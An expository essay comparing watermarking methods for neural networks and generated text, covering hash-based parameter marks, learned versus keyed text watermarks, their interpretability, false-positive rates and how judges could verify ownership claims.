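Yao and colleagues designed NeuralMark, a mark in a model's parameters that resists forging without relying on dates. In the older method, the owner chooses the string and the secret table separately, so a forger can work out a table for any string. In NeuralMark, the string is the hash of the table. A forger who adjusts the table to produce the desired string also changes that string unpredictably, and so cannot work toward a match step by step.

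The string also determines which parameters hold the mark. The program writes the string repeatedly along the list of parameters, keeps only those beside a 1, and repeats the process on the ones it kept. Suppose there are 16 parameters, the owner's string is 1010 and a rival's is 0110. After one round each has eight parameters, four of them shared. After two rounds each has four, with none shared. The rival can then embed another mark without disturbing most of the owner's. If claimants could choose the parameters freely, they could pick ones that already matched their hash, so the hash has to determine the parameters too.

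To pass verification, the string must match the hash of the table, and at least 227 of its 256 bits must match the model (the threshold is 88.29%). A random string matches that many bits with a probability below 1 in 2¹²⁸, so trying many tables until one passes is infeasible. The results below are for an image classifier and come from the later version of the paper by Yao and colleagues.

| Method | Counterfeit string, model unchanged | Owner's string after overwriting at 1,000 times the strength | Owner's string after overwriting at a high learning rate |
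|---|---|---|---|
| Original parameter method | 100% | 53.9% | 62.1% |
| GreedyMark | 50.7% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| VoteMark | 100% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| NeuralMark | 48.6% | 100% | 92.2% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At ten times the rate in the last column, recovery of the owner's string in NeuralMark fell to chance. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from about 92% to 75%, which would make the stolen model much less useful.

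The 48.6% forging figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yao and colleagues tried only ten random strings against NeuralMark. Against the original method and VoteMark, they computed tables to fit counterfeit strings, but they skipped this for NeuralMark, arguing that its hash makes the computation infeasible. The figure therefore confirms that random strings match at chance, and protection against a determined forger depends on the hash function. In the overwriting tests, the rival's string was also detected at 100% every time, so the model ended up with two valid marks. To settle the dispute, Yao and colleagues rely on the owner's copy, which contains only one mark, and a fully trusted verifier.

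NeuralMark needs access to the parameters and does not work on text, but a learned text watermark could borrow its use of hashing. The owner would train the encoder and decoder, then use a hash of the decoder's parameters as the signature. A claimant could not then train a decoder to match its signature, because every training step would change the hash. A 20-bit signature would be too short, since a claimant could make hundreds of slightly different decoders until one matched. At four bits per 80 words, a 256-bit signature would take 5,120 words. A decoder with 97.04% bit accuracy would match about 248 bits, well above a threshold of 227, while one with 86.3% would match about 221 and usually fail. A less extreme threshold would need less text. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would not help with a text that two systems had both marked.

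## What lack of interpretability means for a watermark

Dated commitments and neutral tests would let a judge rely on a decoder that nobody understands, but critics see the lack of understanding as a defect in itself. In *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts*, Tang, Chuang and Hu (2023) acknowledge that learned watermarks spare developers the work of writing rules. They object that these watermarks inherently lack interpretability, which makes their truthfulness doubtful, and that they have no mathematical guarantee of effectiveness, secrecy or robustness.

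### The argument behind the criticism

The objection takes up one sentence of a survey, and Tang and colleagues do not develop it. Spelled out, it seems to run like this:

1. Training, not a person, determines how a learned watermark hides and reads its signal, and the method is spread across the parameters of two networks.
2. Nobody can therefore say why the decoder reads a given text as it does.
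3. A reading that nobody can explain may be false.
4. A mathematical guarantee has to come from a rule that people know.
5. So the readings are open to doubt, and nothing guarantees that the mark is effective, secret or robust.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a guarantee needs a known rule. If the owner draws the signature at random, the draw itself limits the false positive rate, averaged over signatures, whatever the decoder does. The survey by Tang and colleagues leaves false positives off its list of qualities, although they are the error that matters most when an owner accuses somebody. The list covers effectiveness (the owner can embed and verify the mark without spoiling the text), secrecy (an automated classifier cannot pick out marked texts) and robustness (removing the mark takes changes heavy enough to make the text unusable). The criticism is correct for these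 three qualities, because learned watermarks have only test results for them.

Keyed watermarks have fewer guarantees on these points than the contrast suggests. In the version that the survey describes, the model may choose only from a favoured half of the vocabulary at each step. The chance that an ordinary writer does the same for $N$ tokens is 1 in $2^N$, or about one in a million for 20 tokens. This again guarantees only a low rate of false positives. The survey reports an experiment in which a paraphrasing model cut a keyed detector's accuracy from 97% to 80%, and it warns that people who query the model can learn which words the rule favours. Some keyed methods do offer more. Averaged over keys, Gumbel-max chooses each word with exactly the language model's own probability, and no learned text watermark has a comparable proof that it preserves text quality.

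### What exactly is opaque

People who call a watermark uninterpretable may mean that they can't tell what the encoder changed, why the decoder gave its reading, or how often the reading is wrong. An owner can do most about the error rate, by running the decoder on thousands of texts of known origin and counting its mistakes. A handler can test a sniffer dog the same way, on suitcases with known contents, without knowing what the dog smells.

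Elsewhere in the survey, Tang and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence from neural text detectors. They want developers to calibrate confidence scores, so that a score of 98% signals more certainty than one of 90%, and they think this is especially important for networks whose decisions are hard to interpret. They also want results at low false positive rates. They compare a detector that identifies 1% of machine-written texts perfectly and guesses on the rest with one that has a 50.5% chance of being right on any text. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first ever gives an answer worth acting on. A decoder can meet both demands even if nobody understands how it works.

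Understanding how a decoder works matters more when it is used on a kind of text that nobody tested. A keyed detector once gave an ordinary Wikipedia entry a p-value of 10⁻²¹. Because researchers knew how the detector scored each token, they could trace the error to repeated line breaks, and they fixed it by counting repeats once. If a learned decoder had made the same error, its owner could have raised the threshold or retrained the networks, but would not have known which other texts would cause it.

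Why the decoder gives a particular reading is the hardest part to recover. According to the survey, researchers usually use interpretation tools to find out why a neural detector flagged a text. An owner could try these on a watermark decoder, covering one word at a time and running the decoder again. If covering "across" in the sentence about the bridge lowered the decoder's number for the first bit from 0.9 to 0.4, the judge would know that the reading depends on that word, but not why "across" counts towards a 1 in that sentence or whether it would in the next one.

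### What the encoder changed

Anyone with both the original and the marked text can see every change, but it is hard to say which changes carry the signal and how. In *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, Abdelnabi and Fritz looked for a pattern by taking the words that their encoder changes or introduces most often and counting how often each one turns into each of the others.

These words are all among the most common in the data, and the encoder usually leaves them unchanged. When it changes one, the replacement varies. In the published samples, "from" becomes "of" before "their 1987 album", "with" before "limestone" and "at" before "the area". The words the encoder removes are largely the same ones it inserts, and all of them also occur in unmarked text.

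Abdelnabi and Fritz conclude that no fixed rules could describe the changes, and they argue that this helps keep the watermark secret, since an outsider has no telltale word to look for. The counts don't fully support the conclusion. They would reveal a code in which "at" always stands for 0 and "on" for 1, but not one that depends on the neighbouring words, the position in the passage, or several changes taken together. Some such regularity must exist, because the decoder recovers about 97% of the bits from the marked passage alone, but nobody has described it.

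A judge would see the same finding as a problem. An owner who marks text with British and American spellings, as He and colleagues did, can point to the words on the page, but an owner using this system can only point to an "on" and a "with" that look like any other. Producing the original passage would help the judge see what had changed, but an owner with a dated copy of the marked answer could simply compare that copy with the disputed text.

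### Readable rules that make poor marks

A watermark is not necessarily reliable just because people can read its rule. Abdelnabi and Fritz compared their system with a synonym rule based on work from 2006. That rule replaces listed words with synonyms that stand for 0 or 1, so anyone with the list can look up the bits.

| | Synonym rule | Adversarial Watermarking Transformer | Unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
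| Bits read correctly | 83.3% | 86.3% | not applicable |
| Distance from the original's meaning (lower is better) | 3.62 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Average rating by six judges, from 0 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.5 | 4.65 |

The synonym rule did worse on every measure. It lost bits because some passages contained too few listed words to hold the signature. The program also had to replace any listed word that occurred by accident, because the decoder would have read it as a bit. This restricted what the text could contain. One sentence about how "easy" it was to obtain "guns" came out as "soft to obtain artillery". A classifier easily picked out the marked texts.

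Keyed watermarks use a far better rule, but a particular key can still cause too many false positives, so owners have to test it. If the formula for p-values is right, the p-values of unmarked texts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* therefore tests 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts for each combination of method and tokenizer, and keeps the key that gives the most even spread.

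This screening was less informative than it looks. The average p-value over the 100 texts had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across keys, and chance alone would produce 0.029 even if every key were sound. The best of 50 keys will also look excellent through luck. A more useful check ran the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents and compared the false positive rates with the formula. An owner with a learned decoder would need the same kind of check, but a known rule gives the owner a prediction to compare the results with and a way to investigate when they disagree.

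### Whether secrecy requires opacity

Training the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer for secrecy made it harder to interpret. Without the discriminator, its changes were systematic enough for a person to notice, with rare names such as "Bunbury" often replacing "the". An owner could have explained much of that code to a judge with a table of word counts, and an outsider could have found it the same way. The discriminator penalises any regularity it can detect, so training is likely to remove easily explained patterns first.

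Cryptographers avoid this conflict by separating the method from the key. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and designers of keyed watermarks follow the same principle.

The trained parameters of a learned watermark serve as a key that an owner can keep private while the design is public. Abdelnabi and Fritz published their design, but a second system trained from different random starting values could not read the first one's marks. Given the same passage and signature, the first system changed "knowledge of the site" to "knowledge by the site", while the second left that phrase alone and changed "they guided" to "three guided".

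A judge who receives the key to a keyed watermark can go through the text token by token, see which tokens the rule favoured, and recompute the score by hand. A watermark can therefore be secret from outsiders and still transparent to a judge. Learned watermarks lack this transparency because nobody can read the method even with full access to it. Receiving both networks lets a judge run them, but not understand how they reach a result any better than before.

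A keyed mark's transparency also has a drawback, because anyone who sees the key can then imitate or remove the mark. But a learned mark may be less hidden than its designers hope. *Robust Watermarks Leak* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns across different images that the same learned system had marked.

### A mark that people can see

Some researchers have tried to make the result of the check recognisable to anyone. In *ClearStamp* (2024), Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko criticise marks in a model's parameters that only a second trained network can read, arguing that the second network follows no understandable procedure. They also object to rigid thresholds, because a stamp on a photograph might still be obvious to a person when 70% of it is erased, while an automatic test would report it missing.

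ClearStamp's watermark is an image that the network itself produces. A classifier for handwritten digits normally takes in an image and returns ten scores, one per digit. ClearStamp runs the same parameters in the opposite direction, so that ten numbers go in and an image comes out. The owner chooses ten random numbers between −10 and 10 as the key, and an image of four letters, such as "ABCD", as the secret. Training runs only in the backward direction until the key produces the letters, then alternates between the ordinary task and the backward one, so that the network learns to recognise digits while still producing the letters. To check a suspect model, the owner runs it backward on the key and looks at the image.

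Some layers cannot run backwards exactly. Many networks add two signals and pass on only the sum, from which neither signal can be recovered. In these cases, Krauß and colleagues freeze one signal and treat it as part of the key.

They score the image by its structural similarity to the secret, where 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity. The marked digit classifier produced the letters with a similarity of 0.95 and classified 88.37% of test images correctly, against 89.88% for an unmarked one. The unmarked network's image had a similarity of −0.06 and showed no letters. The researchers also stored the text of an 8,544-bit software licence as patterns of black and white squares. After further training, 4.45% of the bits were wrong, even with error correction. If the errors were independent, they would spoil about 30% of the licence's characters, so a reader would recognise the document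 but could not rely on its wording.

The evidence for human judgement comes from attempts to erase the letters, which lowered the similarity to 0.13 and then 0.11. Those values are too low for a safe automatic threshold, yet Krauß and colleagues could still make out the letters. But they knew what to look for, and people who expect to see "ABCD" may find it in noise. Human judgement therefore needs an error rate, just as a decoder does. Researchers could measure it by showing volunteers images from marked and unmarked networks without telling them which letters to expect.

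ClearStamp makes the network's answer readable but doesn't explain how the parameters produce it. For ownership, it matters more that the letters come from the suspect network rather than from a decoder that the owner trained and supplied. The frozen signals weaken this advantage, because a claimant who could choose them freely might be able to make an unmarked network draw the claimant's letters, much as Yao and colleagues computed secret tables to fit arbitrary strings.

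The method does not apply to marks in outputs because it needs the suspect model's parameters. Krauß and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, and a student made by distillation would have new parameters that never learned to draw the letters. The closest equivalent for outputs is Zhang and colleagues' image decoder, which at one stage of its development returned a company logo for any picture. A logo is easy to recognise, but by itself it is no better evidence of where the picture came from than a matching string of bits.

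### A signature in an explanation

Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Explanation as a Watermark* (2025), put the signature in the output of an interpretation tool. Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's prediction. The version they use hides random parts of the input many times, records the model's confidence in the right answer each time, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. If confidence averages 0.9 when one patch of an image is visible and 0.7 when it is hidden, the patch gets a positive weight. If confidence rises when the patch is hidden, the weight is negative. The weights are

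$$W = (M^{T}M + \lambda I)^{-1}M^{T}v$$

where each row of $M$ records which parts one copy kept, $v$ lists the model's confidence for each copy, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small number that steadies the result. A positive weight stands for a 1 and a negative weight for a 0.

The owner trains the model so that, on a secret trigger input, the signs of the weights encode the signature. An extra loss penalises every weight that has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. The model still gives the right answer for the trigger input, unlike a model with a backdoor.

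Shao and colleagues marked an image classifier with a 1,024-bit signature that formed a picture of the letters "AI", and recovered at least 98.9% of its bits. On a task with 100 categories, marking the classifier with 64 or 256 bits reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while 1,024 bits reduced it by up to 3.5 points. They also marked the language model GPT-2 with random strings of 32 to 128 bits and recovered every bit. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 43.3 to 47.0 with the shortest string and 51.1 with the longest, which means it predicted text somewhat worse.

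Unmarked models matched between 37% and 66% of the bits. Their lowest p-value was 0.012, just above the threshold of 0.01, but a value that low is unsurprising among the 56 reported cases. A much stricter threshold would still have detected every marked model, since their p-values were 10⁻⁷ or lower. The "AI" picture is not a random signature, so the false positive rate for the image classifiers has to be estimated from these tests rather than from the coin-toss argument.

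A judge could follow this procedure without trusting any network that the owner supplied. It requires black-box access to the model, preferably with its confidence scores, and arithmetic that anyone can repeat. However, the watermark is in the model itself and leaves no trace in ordinary answers. A copier who distils the model would have no reason to send it the secret input, let alone hundreds of partly hidden versions of that input. Shao and colleagues assume that the copier takes the model itself and lacks the means to train a powerful one.

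Shao and colleagues trained models to give correct predictions with attribution maps unrelated to the reasons for those predictions. A watermark's owner could similarly train a decoder to produce a misleading map of the words behind its reading, then show that map to a judge. This would take deliberate effort, and Shao and colleagues showed it only for a few chosen inputs per model. But in a lawsuit over a single article, one input is enough, so a judge should ask for a decoder with a dated commitment before relying on an explanation of what it read.

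### Rewriting under a keyed rule

Another way to make a text watermark intelligible is to rewrite the text with a neural network but detect the mark without a learned decoder, as in the keyed paraphrasing that *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* evaluates. This removes most of what a judge could not follow. Nobody can fully explain why the language model worded a sentence a certain way, but the evidence depends only on the key and a formula.

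Watermarking can damage the text. In the researchers' example, from *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells the Ghost that it may be a bit of undigested beef. The rewritten passage has a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and an automatic measure puts its similarity in meaning at 0.904 out of 1. But the crumb of cheese is missing, and "more of gravy than of grave" has become "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun. Similar damage occurs in other languages. At one setting, the similarity score was 0.954 for English and 0.888 for Russian, although the measure may be less accurate for Russian.

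When the model rewrote 4,000 tokens at once, it shortened them to about 70% of their length. When it rewrote them in chunks of 500 tokens, with the preceding text as context, it kept 86% of the length and left a much stronger watermark.

Computer code is the hardest case. The researchers used Gumbel-max on short programming exercises at a high temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. The table gives results for four sizes of the Llama model at a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

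| Parameters of the rewriting model | Programs that still pass their tests | Mark found in the passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 16% | 29% |
| 3 billion | 53% | 13% |
| 8 billion | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion | 90% | 0% |

The largest model kept most programs working, but it usually gave one token such a high probability that the key had very little effect on which tokens it chose. A learned decoder would have the same problem, because the limit comes from the token choices in which the watermark is hidden.

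### The case for learned watermarks

Defenders of learned watermarks can point out that these watermarks carry more information, need no hand-written rules, and work on existing text.

The claim about capacity is strong for images, where learned systems hide hundreds of bits. For text, it depends on the comparison. The Meta researchers put the older editing methods at one or two bits per sentence. The Adversarial Watermarking Transformer hides four bits in 80 words, or one bit per sentence of about 20 words, which is no improvement. REMARK-LLM hides nearly three bits per sentence at its eight-bit setting. Keyed watermarks that carry many bits have since appeared, so capacity is no longer a reason to accept a decoder that nobody can explain.

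A keyed watermark needs no rules about grammar or meaning, because the same short calculation covers the whole vocabulary and the language model handles the grammar. The argument Abdelnabi and Fritz made against hand-written rules in 2020 therefore doesn't apply to it. Their argument was good at the time, because methods based on grammar took a lot of engineering, relied on words that people had labelled by meaning, and failed on sentences that didn't fit the rules. For example, a sentence without an object can't be made passive.

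The best remaining argument for a learned watermark is that it can mark existing text. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried training a language model to hide the signature while writing, but the decoder became less accurate when the model generated text freely. A separate encoder avoided this problem because it works on finished text from any source. Rewriting under a keyed rule can now mark finished text too, but it changes the text much more. The learned encoder alters only a few words, although it sometimes produces errors such as "He is could present".

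Changing fewer words gives weaker evidence. The Dickens passage has about 160 words, enough for the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer to hide eight bits, four in each of two passages. Even if all eight matched, the p-value would be 1 in 256, more than 200 times higher than with keyed rewriting. An author might accept that to keep almost every word, particularly in a long book, which can hold many more bits. A chatbot's developer has no finished text to preserve, because it controls the model and can apply a keyed watermark as the model writes.
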